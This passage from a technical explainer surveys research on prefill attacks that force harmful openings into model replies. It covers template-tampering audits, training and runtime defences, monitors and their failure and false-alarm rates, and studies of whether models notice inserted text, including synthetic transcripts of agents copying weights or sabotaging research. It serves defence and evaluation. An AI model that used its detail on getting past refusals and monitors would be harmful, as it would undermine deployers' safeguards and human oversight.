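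The misprinted empty messages in vLLM's Kimi K2 setup, described earlier, were an accident of this kind, and no check on incoming messages could have caught them. Anyone who uses a third-party template such as *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates* also has to trust its maintainers, who can influence the start of every reply. Checking that the weights are genuine doesn't help when the template is in a separate file.

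A deployer can look for tampering in the following order:

1. Find the template file that the server actually loads, and compare it with the developer's file for the same model version. A difference is not proof of tampering, since hosts change templates for tool calls and repairs, but someone should be able to explain every changed line.
2. Read the conditions. Official templates look for roles, tools, reasoning settings and structural tags. They have little reason to look for ordinary words, names or dates in a user's message.
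3. Render a large sample of real conversations with both templates and compare the token IDs. One short test conversation is unlikely to trigger text that appears only under a rare condition.
4. In production, render each request a second time with a trusted copy of the template on a separate machine, and raise an alarm if the result differs from the logged input.

The fourth check is the most reliable because it catches text that is inserted only under certain conditions, when those conditions are met. But it requires the host's token log, so customers of a hosted service have to use token counts and comparisons between hosts instead.

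Access to the template should be controlled as strictly as access to the product's code. The deployer can record a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of the approved file, configure the server to start only if the template matches it, and require a second person to approve changes. If the serving software accepts templates in requests, the deployer should turn that option off. Otherwise an API user can write the opening through the template even when the check on the last message works.

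## Training and monitoring models to withstand a forced opening

Developers and hosts that cannot reject partial replies can try to make the model recover from a harmful opening. They can change its training examples, its training objective or the way the software generates text, or add a separate monitor that stops the reply.

### Training on replies that begin badly

Qi and colleagues blamed shallow alignment partly on a lack of training replies that start to help and then refuse, so in 2024 they built 256 of them. Each combined a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer and a refusal that breaks in abruptly. Half the time k was zero, which gives a normal refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. To preserve the model's other abilities, the researchers mixed in harmless instructions with the answers the model had originally given. Training minimised this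 loss:

loss = 0.2 × [−log p(refusal | request, first k harmful tokens)] + 0.8 × [−log p(original answer | harmless instruction)]

The harmful tokens appear only after the bar, as context, so the model learns to refuse after them without learning to write them.

The researchers applied this to the chat version of Llama-2-7B. When the reply was forced to open with 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The training also helped against an attack it did not target, which adds a computer-optimised string to the prompt. The success rate of that attack on AdvBench fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. On ordinary instructions, the model did slightly worse after the training, winning 49.5% of comparisons against an older reference model, down from 51.8%.

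*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models with much longer openings, forcing up to 2,500 tokens of harmful text. After 500 tokens, a version of Gemma-2-9B with recovery training refused 47% to 61% of requests, depending on the collection of requests, while the ordinary version refused at most 1.3%. The training still helps at that depth, but far less than you would expect from Qi and colleagues' figures. The protection may fade because Qi and colleagues used harmful beginnings of no more than 100 tokens.

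The protection also wears off with further training. After only 50 steps on harmless instructions, refusals following a 100-token opening dropped from 90% to 10%. A deployer who customises such a model therefore needs to repeat the prefill test, even if the new training data contains nothing harmful. The effect on over-refusal depends on the model. The Gemma version refused slightly fewer of XSTest's safe prompts than the original did (12.8% against 14.0%), while the Llama-2 version refused more harmless requests than its original.

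### Measuring the safety effect by token position

Safety training can reach further into a reply without any artificial recovery examples. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that trains on pairs of replies and makes the safe one more likely relative to the unsafe one. Their version, Staged-Competence, changes the order of the pairs:

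1. The model answers each request before any safety training. A program measures how similar that answer is to the safe and the unsafe reply in the pair. The closer it is to the unsafe one, the harder the pair.
2. The pairs go into three groups, from easy to hard, and training takes one group at a time.
3. Within a group, training starts with the easiest pairs and lets in harder ones at a slowing rate.
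4. DPO limits how far a model may move from a fixed reference copy. After each group, the newly trained model becomes the reference for the next.

To see how deep the effect went, the researchers took 200 unsafe replies from their test data and calculated, for each of the first 128 tokens:

suppression at position t = log p(token t) before training − log p(token t) after training

Between positions 20 and 100, suppression averaged 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with Staged-Competence. If these are natural logarithms, a typical unsafe token became about 27 times less likely with standard DPO and about 8,000 times less likely with Staged-Competence.

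Suppression covers only the token that the unsafe reply contains, while the divergence used to diagnose shallow alignment compares the model's predictions for every possible next token. A model could score well on suppression by making one harmful wording unlikely and another more likely, so an attack test should accompany the figure.

In that test, forcing the start of a known harmful answer succeeded on 29.1% of requests for Llama-3-8B, down from 41.6% with standard DPO. The rate fell from 60.0% to 23.5% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.2% to 15.3% for Yi-1.5-9B. Depth evidently helps, but the amount of suppression doesn't predict how much. Total suppression had roughly tripled on all three models, but the attack success rate fell by 30% on Llama-3-8B and 61% on Qwen3-8B.

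Scores on two general ability tests changed by at most about three points, and over-refusal on XSTest stayed near zero. The main experiments started from models that had already been edited not to refuse, so that all the safety had to come from the new training. The gains were small on the original releases of the same models, which already refused most harmful requests.

Kumar and colleagues also found that 82.2% of the replies labelled as preferred in one popular safety dataset were unsafe, because the label only meant "safer than the other one". Training on those pairs unchanged rewards harmful answers. Any developer can check a dataset for this problem.

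### Rewarding recovery from flawed reasoning

For reasoning models, the forced text can go into the reasoning stage, where the model may continue a bad line of thought for several paragraphs before it answers. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces RECAP, a reinforcement learning method that inserts up to 500 words of reasoning from other models into half of the safety prompts. Harmful requests get unsafe reasoning from a weaker model, and harmless requests get over-cautious reasoning from a model trained to refuse. The reward depends only on the final answer, so the model has to abandon the inserted reasoning to get it. The training updates apply only to the text the model writes after the insertion.

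An 8-billion-parameter Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave safe answers 45.1% of the time when its reasoning began with inserted unsafe text. Plain reinforcement learning, without inserted reasoning, raised this to 79.2%, and RECAP raised it to 98.7%. Plain reinforcement learning also lowered the model's helpfulness score on XSTest from 90.4% to 78.0%. With RECAP the score was 91.9%, probably because RECAP also trains on over-cautious openings. Mathematics scores stayed about the same or improved slightly.

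Two variations show why the method works. When the inserted reasoning was safe, the model did worse than with no insertion, because it could get the reward by continuing the inserted text. When every safety prompt had an insertion, the model became less safe than when only some did, because it had too little training in starting safe reasoning itself.

Peng and colleagues also tested their model against attacks designed to defeat it. When they replaced all of its reasoning with unsafe text, so that it had to answer at once, 98.1% of its answers were safe. When they restarted the same bad reasoning three times in one reply, 97.4% were safe.

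A rival team, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), got a very different result in *Self-ReSET*. They trained their own copies of RECAP and tested them on reasoning that gradually turns harmful while playing down how serious the request is. The copies recovered in 2.0% of cases on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 10.5% on the 8-billion-parameter Llama. They gave safe answers in 86.9% to 98.9% of cases on two tests of plain harmful requests, so they weren't simply broken. More likely, RECAP learned to reject openly bad reasoning, which is what its training contained.

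Self-ReSET tries to fix this by collecting the model's own mistakes during training. A guard model labels the reasoning token by token. When it marks two tokens in a row as unsafe, the software stores the reasoning up to and including the first unsafe token. Later training runs start from these stored beginnings and reward a safe answer. New failures replace old ones, so the store reflects the model's current errors.

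On the gradual reasoning, Self-ReSET recovered in 23.5% of cases for Qwen and 37.0% for Llama, a clear improvement, but most of these attacks still worked. The method also learns only from mistakes that the guard detects, and subtle mistakes are the hardest to detect. On Qwen3-8B, Self-ReSET handled 95.1% of disguised harmful requests safely, compared with 80.2% for the copy of RECAP, and compliance with XSTest's harmless prompts fell from 98.8% to 96.4%.

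### Changing the training objective

Besides their recovery examples, Qi and colleagues proposed a way to protect a model's first tokens during later fine-tuning. It is an objective that limits how far the predictions for those tokens can drift from the original model's. Each token in the training data counts with a weight:

weight = 2 / (1 + (p_now / p_original)^β)

Here p_now is the probability the model currently gives the token, and p_original is the probability it gave before fine-tuning. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely, and a larger β makes it shrink faster. The researchers set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become ten times as likely as it was before fine-tuning, its weight is about 0.02 if it is the third token of the reply and about 0.89 if it is the thirtieth.

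Normal fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2's rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 88.9%. When the training used weights that protect the first five tokens of a reply, the rate reached only 4.6%. The model still learned most harmless tasks about as well, though its score on school mathematics rose to only 37.4%, compared with 41.7% after normal training. The method suits a company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers. It does not address prefill attacks directly, because an attacker who supplies the first five tokens bypasses that protection.

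Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, train against forced openings as part of a defence aimed mainly at people who edit a model's weights. Their objective has four terms. The first makes harmful and harmless requests harder to tell apart along the direction in the activations that such edits remove. Two more preserve the model's existing refusals and answers to harmless requests. The last rewards the model for refusing after an agreeable opening. The software draws a new opening from a varied pool for every prompt at every step, which should keep the model from learning to resist only one phrase.

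When Qwen2.5-7B was forced to open its replies with an offer to help, INSEP lowered the average harm score from 0.101 to 0.022, on a scale where 1 is the worst. Over-refusal rose from 5.1% to 6.4%, and general knowledge scores did not change. The undefended model was already fairly resistant to this opening, so INSEP had little room to improve it.

In the same comparison, ART and ReFAT, both designed to withstand weight editing, raised the harm score under the forced opening to 0.302 and 0.528. A third method, LAT, had the lowest score of all at 0.002, but answered fewer questions directly. None of the six methods compared with INSEP had a training term for forced openings, so INSEP had an advantage by design. Still, a developer cannot assume that a model hardened against one attack has become safer against another.

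*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that some models may need training on forced openings specifically. It describes training against attacks in the prompt, then tests five models with forced openings of 5 to 25 tokens. The average success rate of these openings fell from 49.6% to 21.7% with the training, but on Llama-3-8B it stayed between 83.5% and 87.5%.

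### Teaching a model to withdraw its reply

All the methods so far leave the bad opening in the reply and have the model change course after it. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024) instead trains the model to write a special reset token when its partial reply is unsafe, and then to answer again from the start. The unsafe text stays in the model's input, where it can help the model recognise the problem, but the software removes everything up to the reset token before the user gets the reply. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) describes this approach as another way to extend safety training beyond the first few tokens.

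A full reset is wasteful when the problem appears late in a long answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) has the model name the type of violation and then go back a stated number of tokens, which keeps the acceptable part.

Both designs depend on software that acts on the special tokens. A product that streams its replies may already have displayed the text that the model withdraws. A full reset also deletes a deployer's own opening, including the curly brace that a program expects, so the product must handle replies without it.

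### Reinserting the assistant header

Any-Depth Alignment needs no retraining. It relies on the tokens that the chat template places between the user's message and the reply, known as the assistant header. In safety training, refusals come directly after these tokens, again and again. Zhang and colleagues found that the header still triggers a safety judgement when it appears in the middle of a harmful reply. In the simpler version of their method, the host's software does the following:

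1. It pauses the reply at regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens, and makes a temporary copy of the generation at that point.
2. It adds the assistant header to the end of the copy, as if a new reply were about to begin.
3. It lets the model write up to 20 tokens.
4. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software returns the refusal and ends the reply. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues the original.

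The harmful text is now in an earlier turn, and the model is at the start of a new one, where it usually refuses. Similarly, Jeon and colleagues found that starting a new turn corrected reasoning errors much better than adding a word to the existing turn.

A second version skips the trial text. It applies a probe, trained on harmful and harmless conversations, to the model's activations at the inserted header to determine whether to stop. The signal at the header becomes clearer as harmful text accumulates, while the signal at the last ordinary token of the reply becomes less clear. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds regardless of reply length, whereas a separate guard model took almost 500 milliseconds for a reply of 10,000 tokens.

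On Gemma-2-9B, after 500 forced tokens, the trial-text version refused 79% to 94% of harmful requests, and the probe version refused at least 99.7%. The probe still detected more than 99% of attacks with 100-token openings after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on harmless data, which had undone recovery training. Using the probe requires access to the model's activations, which customers of a hosted model don't have. In both versions, some harmful text can reach the user before a check stops the reply.

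Papers disagree on how often these defenses make models refuse safe prompts. *Any-Depth Alignment* reports false alarms on 6.2% of XSTest's safe prompts with the trial-text version and 0.4% with the probe. When Yang and colleagues compared both with J-Anchor on three newer models, the models refused 38% to 48% of those prompts with the trial-text version. With the probe, refusal rates were 8.4% on Llama-3.1-8B, 40.8% on Qwen3.5-4B and 60.4% on Gemma-4-E4B.

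Part of the gap comes from what each study counted. The original study counted only alarms raised by the checks, while Yang and colleagues counted every refusal, including those the model would have made anyway. This explains only a little of the gap, because the undefended models refused just 6% to 12% of the prompts. The models also differ between the studies, and a probe may need more careful fitting to each one.

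Checking a reply repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. If a single check wrongly stopped 3% of harmless replies, ten independent checks would stop 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. Checks on the same reply overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but a host should still measure false alarms over whole replies of realistic length.

### Restoring the refusal signal

J-Anchor changes the activations while the model processes the opening. It builds on Yang and colleagues' finding that the refusal signal fades over a forced opening while the harm signal remains detectable. J-Anchor takes a reading just before the opening, where the attacker's text cannot affect it, and uses that reading as the standard for the rest of the reply.

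The readings are in standard deviations above the average for harmless requests. If neither the refusal nor the harm signal is high enough at that point, the method leaves the reply alone. Otherwise it sets a target for each of several refusal directions in the activations:

target = ρ × (the larger of the refusal reading and the harm reading)

The multiplier ρ is 2 or 3, depending on the model. With a refusal reading of 1.5, a harm reading of 2 and ρ at 3, the target is 6. If the refusal signal has fallen to 0.5 partway through the opening, the method adds enough of the refusal direction to raise it by 5.5. Once the model is writing freely, the method intervenes only when the signal drops below its original 1.5.

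Without a defence, short fixed openings succeeded on 54% to 89% of harmful requests for the three main models. With J-Anchor, they succeeded on at most 3.8%, and forcing 500 tokens succeeded on at most 2.5%. A fourth model, Qwen3-8B, did worse, at 11.5% on one collection. Llama-3.1-8B refused XSTest's safe prompts as often with J-Anchor as without it, while refusals rose from 6.0% to 6.4% on Qwen3.5-4B and from 12.0% to 16.0% on Gemma-4-E4B. Mathematics scores stayed close to normal.

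In a control that used random directions, 34.5% to 49.5% of short-opening attacks still worked on three of the four models, which supports the explanation for those models. On Gemma-4, random directions worked almost as well as the real ones, so it is unclear whether the method restored refusal there or only disrupted the harmful answer. The published tests also do not include an attacker who knows about J-Anchor and disguises the request to keep the first reading low.

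The over-refusal tests in this study used harmless requests without a forced opening, so they don't show whether a defended model still continues a deployer's own opening properly. A deployer should check this on harmless traffic with the product's real opening, especially if a program has to read the output.

### Protective openings

A host can also insert text to prompt a safety check. In *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tested this on six models that accept images. A separate model scored the reasoning for safety as it appeared. When the score fell below a threshold, their software inserted "Wait, think safely" and let the reasoning continue. On one model, the attack success rate fell from 63.3% to 5.7%, while accuracy on visual mathematics problems fell only from 65.2% to 65.0%. Intervening within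 the first three reasoning steps was usually enough.

These attacks were jailbreaks in the model's input, such as harmful text hidden in an image, so the size of the gain may not carry over to forced openings. Having the software insert the protective phrase later would still suit a prefill attack, because the phrase would come after the attacker's words. If the template always adds the phrase, it comes before any text the user supplies, so the attacker's words come last.

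Protective text can also make a model less safe. Peng and colleagues started several models' reasoning with 200 words from the safest model in their group. The share of safe answers rose from 14.0% to 51.1% for the weakest model and hardly changed for one that was already fairly safe. It fell from 95.2% to 84.4% for Qwen3-4B, which is from another family.

### Monitors that read the prompt or the reply

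A classifier that reads only the user's request gives the same score whatever text someone places in the reply. This holds for a separate guard model, which never receives the reply, and for a probe on the activations that the main model computes at the prompt, before it reaches the reply. Kwon notes that commercial input filters already have this protection.

Kwon's probe flagged every attacked AdvBench request and raised no false alarms on ordinary instructions. It was much weaker on unfamiliar wording. Harmful requests in the style of its training data scored about 0.97 on average, but those in XSTest, which are phrased differently, averaged 0.49, just under the alarm threshold of 0.5. The probe also flagged 12% of XSTest's harmless prompts that sound harmful. Training on a wider mix of harmful requests made it more sensitive but raised that false alarm rate to 64%.

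Even a 12% false-alarm rate on harmless requests that sound alarming can be high. If a service received 100,000 requests a day, of which 100 were harmful and 2,000 only sounded alarming, the monitor would raise 240 false alarms and at most 100 correct ones, so about seven in ten alarms would be wrong. A host would do better to use the alarm to start a second, slower check than to refuse automatically.

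The protection covers only text placed in the reply, because an attacker who rewrites the request changes the monitor's input. The prompt also contains nothing harmful to detect if the request is innocuous and the harmful subject appears only in the reply's opening.

Monitors that also read the reply cover that case. In Any-Depth Alignment's tests on Gemma-2-9B, two external guard models read each request along with 500 tokens of forced harmful text. Meta's Llama Guard 4 blocked 91% to 95% of the replies, and IBM's Granite Guardian blocked 96% to 100%. Llama Guard wrongly flagged 13.2% of replies to general knowledge questions but only 1.3% of replies to XSTest's safe prompts, while Granite Guardian wrongly flagged 3.1% and 8.6%. A low false-alarm rate on one public test is weak evidence of a low rate on another, so a host needs to test a guard on its own traffic.

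### Results side by side

The table lists the main results for forced openings. For Staged-Competence, RECAP and Self-ReSET, "without" means the same type of training without the method's special feature, and for the others it means the undefended model. The three rows just above the monitor come from Yang and colleagues' tests on StrongREJECT and XSTest.

| Defence | Model | Forced text | Harmful replies, without → with | Harmless requests refused, without → with | Test conditions |
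|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery examples | Llama-2-7B | 40 tokens of a harmful answer | 57.0% → 4.5% | Not measured in the same test | Own |
| Staged-Competence | Three models, 8 to 9 billion | Start of a harmful answer | 34–60% → 15–29% | Near zero in both | Own |
| INSEP | Qwen2.5-7B | An offer to help | Harm score 0.101 → 0.022 | 5.1% → 6.4% | Own |
| RECAP | R1-distilled Llama, 8 billion | Openly unsafe reasoning | 20.8% → 1.3% | 22.0% → 8.1% (unhelpful replies) | Own |
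| Self-ReSET | R1-distilled Llama, 8 billion | Gradually harmful reasoning | 99.0% → 63.0% | 8.8% → 1.6% | Own |
| Any-Depth Alignment, trial text | Llama-3.1, Gemma-4, Qwen3.5 | Short fixed opening | 65–83% → 0–1% | 6–12% → 38–48% | Shared |
| Any-Depth Alignment, probe | Llama-3.1, Gemma-4, Qwen3.5 | Short fixed opening | 65–83% → 0–5% | 6–12% → 8–60% | Shared |
| J-Anchor | Llama-3.1, Gemma-4, Qwen3.5 | Short fixed opening | 65–83% → 0–1% | 6–12% → 6–16% | Shared |
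| Prompt monitor | Qwen2.5-1.5B | "Sure, here is" | All attacked requests flagged | 12% false alarms | Own |

Only the three rows marked "shared" can be ranked against each other, because they used the same models, requests, openings and scorer. In those rows, J-Anchor stops about as many attacks as its rivals with far fewer needless refusals, though its own developers ran the comparison. Self-ReSET looks weakest because it was tested on the hardest reasoning, on which RECAP did worse. INSEP's figures are average scores rather than shares of replies, and its forced opening was mild.

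The defences also act at different stages, so a host can combine them. A prompt monitor works before the reply starts but misses disguised requests. The header probe becomes more reliable as harmful text builds up.

### Who controls the weights

Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can switch off the header checks, J-Anchor's corrections, the protective text and the monitors, since all of these are software around the model. *Any-Depth Alignment* acknowledges this and recommends its method for servers under the operator's control. The same person can also ignore a reset token or block the model from writing it.

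Training is harder to remove because it is part of the weights, but it can still be undone, as when 50 harmless steps erased most of the recovery training. Editing the weights is even quicker. In Brugere and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-7B, a standard edit that removes the refusal direction produced an average harm score of 0.801 without the INSEP defence and 0.052 with it. When a tool searched automatically for the best edit, the scores were 0.847 without INSEP and 0.171 with it.

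INSEP makes this kind of tampering much less effective, at least for the edits tested. The researchers did not test fine-tuning on harmful data or an attacker who searches for a new direction in the defended model. They describe their method as making attacks harder.

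## Testing whether a model notices an inserted opening

A model can learn to abandon a forced opening without recognising that someone else wrote it. Recognition still matters, because many tests use prefills to find out how a model behaves. Suppose a tester begins a reply with the first steps of a fraud and the model abandons them. If the model treats those steps as someone else's, the test measures its reaction to another author's text and doesn't show whether it would also stop a fraud it had begun itself.

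A model processes a token the same way whoever wrote it, so it can detect an inserted opening only if the opening doesn't match the reply it was likely to write.

### Flagging the text, turning back or claiming it

Suppose a model always prefers indie games to blockbusters, and a tester starts its reply with praise for blockbusters. When asked, the model may say that someone inserted the praise. It may go back to recommending indie games but say that it wrote the whole reply. Or it may recommend blockbusters and say the same.

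Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, use "detection" to mean that a model flags the inserted text and "resistance" to mean that it returns to its usual answer. They score the two separately because a model can follow the text and then flag it.

Their test began with 1,527 everyday choices, such as tea or coffee. They asked a model each question in seven wordings and kept the question only if the answer was the same every time, so that a later change was unlikely to come from wording or chance. Trivial subjects also make the results easier to interpret, because a model that rejects an inserted plan to seize power may be refusing harmful content without noticing that it didn't write the plan.

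The researchers then inserted text that argued for or against the model's usual choice. In a follow-up message, they asked the model whether anyone had inserted part of its earlier text, and allowed only the answers "me" and "not me". As a control, they asked the same question after replies they had not altered.

### Balanced accuracy on invented counts

Without controls, a model that disowns everything would get a perfect score. Plain accuracy is also misleading when the two groups differ in size, so Wang and colleagues average the success rates on each:

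balanced accuracy = ½ × [P("me" | untouched reply) + P("not me" | inserted text)]

A model that guesses scores 50%. The invented results below come from 200 replies with inserted openings and 800 untouched ones.

| Model | Inserted openings flagged | Untouched replies flagged | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 80% | 50% |
| B | 70 (35%) | 0 | 87% | 67.5% |
| C | 180 (90%) | 440 (55%) | 54% | 67.5% |

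Model A always answers "me" and still gets 80% plain accuracy. Models B and C have the same balanced accuracy but make very different errors. If 100 of 10,000 replies had an inserted opening, C would flag 90 of them along with 5,445 untouched replies. B would flag 35, perhaps with no false alarms. However, zero false alarms in 800 replies is compatible with a true rate of almost 0.4%, and at that rate B would raise about as many false alarms as correct flags. A tester should therefore report the detection rate and the false-alarm rate alongside balanced accuracy.

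### Detection and false alarms by model

Claude Opus 4.5 never flagged an untouched reply in the main test. How often it flagged text arguing against its preference depended on the text's position.

| Position of the inserted text | Flagged | Flagged but followed | Abandoned without flagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a visible reasoning block | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| At the start of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
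| As a complete earlier reply | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Text inserted at the start of the answer most resembles a deployer's fixed opening. Opus flagged about a third of these openings, usually after it had already gone along with them.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged much more, including 89% of the inserted reasoning and 66% of the answer openings. Its false alarm rate was 2.6% for answer openings and 4.0% for earlier replies. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest false alarm rate, at 7.9% for reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek V3 flagged almost nothing. Newer models have replaced the leading models in this test, and outsiders cannot repeat the answer-opening test on Claude 4.6 or later.

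The way the model is questioned changes the result considerably. When Wang and colleagues let Opus reason before it answered, its balanced accuracy on inserted reasoning rose from 72% to 96%. Its score fell when the question did not mention prefill attacks. With a warning in the system prompt, Opus flagged and resisted more inserted text, but it also resisted 12% of unaltered earlier replies, up from 1%.

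### Style affects detection and preference affects resistance

To separate style from content, the researchers had four other models rephrase the inserted text while keeping its argument. Changing the style multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 for Opus 4.5, 5.7 for Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 for Haiku 4.5. A multiplier of 4.7 would raise a detection rate of 10% to about 34%. Arguing against the model's preference instead of for it multiplied the odds by less than two, and for Haiku that effect could be due to chance. Gemini 3 Flash showed the opposite pattern, with a multiplier of 3.7 for preference and no effect of style.

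In all eight models, text that argued against the model's usual choice multiplied the odds of resistance by between 6.5 and 32. Part of this effect is built into the measure, because a model has nothing to turn back from when the text argues for its usual answer. Style had only small and inconsistent effects. This result is more informative, because it means that a model can flag foreign-sounding text far more often than text in its own voice and still resist it no more often.

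Two further tests support the distinction between detection and resistance. When the writer of the inserted text had five of the model's own replies to imitate, Opus's detection rates fell to 6% for reasoning and zero for the other two positions, while resistance fell less. When the questions concerned ethics and power-seeking, Opus's resistance to inserted reasoning rose from 49% to 87%, but its balanced accuracy fell from 67% to 53%, close to chance. When it objected, it blamed a leading question or called the inserted text its own mistake.

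A reply that departs from its opening is poor evidence that the model noticed an insertion. Recovery from an inserted error is also poor evidence, because a model can correct a false step and still treat it as its own.

### What this means for tests that use prefills

Wang and colleagues are most concerned about tests that give a model a transcript of its own apparent misconduct and check whether it continues. They used 500 synthetic transcripts in which an agent does things such as copying model weights or sabotaging research. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 said in 88% of cases that the earlier turns were not its own. If a model stops because it notices this, a developer could overestimate its alignment.

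The 88% can't be compared with a false alarm rate, because models rarely produce such serious misconduct by themselves and the researchers had no genuine examples to test. Some of the answers counted in the 88% may express disapproval of the conduct.

Harmless transcripts allowed proper controls, and in those tests the models' answers often depended on irrelevant clues. Some models were more likely to claim coding work as their own if it had succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and said it remembered "the whole thinking process". Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly all the coding transcripts, including most of its own successful ones. In another case, the testing software had added tags to GPT-5.2's messages that the tested model received but the transcript viewer did not show. Removing them changed Opus 4.5's answers on chat logs by 24 percentage points.

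Wang and colleagues recommend that evaluators who rely on prefills measure awareness in the same experiment, report detection and resistance separately, and make the inserted text more realistic. They also advise checking the raw requests for stray formatting, as in the audit of a fixed opening.

Models hardly ever mention tampering unless asked. In a further experiment, 14 models continued conversations in which the researchers had replaced one assistant message, and every model explicitly mentioned tampering less than 1% of the time. When asked to rate how suspicious a message was, Opus 4.6 gave a replaced message a higher score than an untouched one about 80% of the time.

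### Self-reports after a harmful reply

*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim, 2026) tested ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on 1,085 harmful requests. The researchers forced a harmful opening, let the model finish the reply and then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" On requests where the opening had changed whether the model refused, the models said they had intended an average of 25.3% of the prefilled replies.

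That average needs the control beside it, so the researchers calculated:

recognition gap = P(claims reply | untouched) − P(claims reply | prefilled)

Qwen3-14B had the largest gap, 74 points. It claimed about 87% of its untouched replies and 12.7% of the prefilled ones. The models with 3 or 4 billion parameters had small or negative gaps. Qwen3-4B claimed only 5.5% of its replies after successful attacks, but this is weak evidence that it noticed the prefills, because it didn't reliably claim its untouched replies more often.

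The results differed when the models were asked whether anyone had tampered with the response. The three larger Qwen models nearly always said no, with or without a prefill, so their gap was zero. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B had gaps of about 27 and 24 points.

Much of the signal seems to come from how harmful the reply is. In the main comparison, the untouched reply was typically a refusal and the prefilled one was harmful, so a model could tell them apart by content alone. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted harmless, irrelevant text instead, the gap almost disappeared for the Qwen models. It remained for the two Gemma models they checked, so this explanation does not hold for every model family.

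Editing the weights to remove the refusal direction brought the gap to within 6 points of zero on all six models tested. This suggests that refusing and disowning a reply rely partly on the same mechanisms. Removing a random direction also narrowed the gap on several models, and by about as much on Qwen3-14B, so part of the effect may come from disrupting the model generally.

Three training methods widened the gap on the question used in training for every model from 8 to 32 billion parameters, but the improvement did not carry over to the question about tampering. Llama-3.1-8B's gap on that question fell from 12.7 points to at most 5.3. The training also made prefill attacks succeed more often on most models, by up to 28.6 points. Nguyen and colleagues recommend using an independent guard instead of self-reports.

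### Recognition inside the model

A model may process its own text differently from other text even if its replies don't mention the difference. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured the entropy of models' next-token predictions, which is low when a model is confident. In chat-trained models, this entropy was three to four times lower on their own output than on other text.

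A model's own text might simply be easier to predict, so the researchers had five models read one another's answers to the same 20 prompts. Each model was most confident when reading its own answers. This difference in confidence was close to zero in models of about 2 billion parameters, grew with model size, and did not appear in a base model.

A model predicts later tokens less confidently after an opening that departs from its plan. A chat model asked to think of a food has usually selected one before it produces its first token. When researchers began the reply with "Haggis is", the model's later predictions were less certain than when the same words followed a request to describe haggis. The effect appeared in all eight subjects they tried. A model can therefore behave differently after a prefill than after its own opening, even if it never flags the prefill.

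Asvin G. and Lindsey also asked Llama-3.1-70B whether someone had prefilled its answer. For five topics, the model assigned a probability of 56% to 99% to "prefilled" when that was true. The researchers then kept the visible text but replaced the model's stored computations for the user's message with those from the specific request, such as the one to describe haggis. The probability fell below 1% for four topics and to 16% for the fifth. The reverse change produced false reports of a prefill for all eight topics.

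The replacement worked even after the model had finished its answer. The model therefore seems to check its answer against a plan stored at the user's message when it has to report. The part of the change related to surprise and entropy had no effect on the report. So, at least in this model and on these simple prompts, the model doesn't answer the question using whatever makes it more confident on its own text.

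That separation may help explain why reasoning models are poor at detecting edits to reasoning text. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) edited half of the reasoning texts they gave to four open models. Even with a warning, the models detected changes only slightly better than chance, and often no better. They were no better at detecting changes to their own reasoning than to another model's. They could often locate an irrelevant inserted step, but almost never a deleted or paraphrased one.

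### Making a model accept a word it had disowned

Nguyen and colleagues took their question about intention from an experiment in Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025). Claude models read a sentence and had to say the first word that came to mind, but the researcher forced the reply to be a random word, such as "bread". When asked whether they had meant to say it, the models typically said it was an accident.

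Lindsey then repeated the conversation, but added a pattern for "bread" to the model's activations while it read the sentence, before the forced word. Claude Opus 4.1 more often accepted that it had intended the word, and invented a reason why it had come to mind. The tests covered 50 pairs of sentences and words, with patterns for unrelated words as a control. Adding the matching pattern after the forced word did not have this effect.

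The experiment shows that the model's report depends partly on what the model had represented before the reply, so it is more than a guess from the visible text. It also shows that the report can sound sincere and still be wrong. Lindsey calls the capacity "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

### A model's own account as a check

A model's "not me" answer about an opening can justify a closer look if the model rarely gives that answer about openings it did write in the same kind of conversation. Measuring this false alarm rate requires replies that certainly have no inserted text. A tester can produce them by running an open model on their own machine, but a customer of a closed service can't, because the host may have added an opening to every reply.

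An answer of "me" is much weaker evidence. Opus 4.5 missed about two thirds of the inserted answer openings in the standard test, and all of them when the writer imitated the model's style. The experiments also mostly used opinions, harmful answers and out-of-place words. A curly brace, or a think tag that appeared throughout training, probably creates too little mismatch for the model to notice.

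The model's explanation is even less trustworthy than its verdict. In 97% of the times Opus flagged inserted reasoning and explained why, it cited the unusual structure, mostly the visible thinking tag. But published examples of its untouched replies contain the same tag, and it seldom flagged those.

A model's self-report can therefore prompt an investigation, but settling the question requires the audit's log of token IDs. When an experiment needs a prefill, a more useful check is to write it in several styles, including the model's own, and see whether the result changes.

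## Deciding what to disclose about an opening

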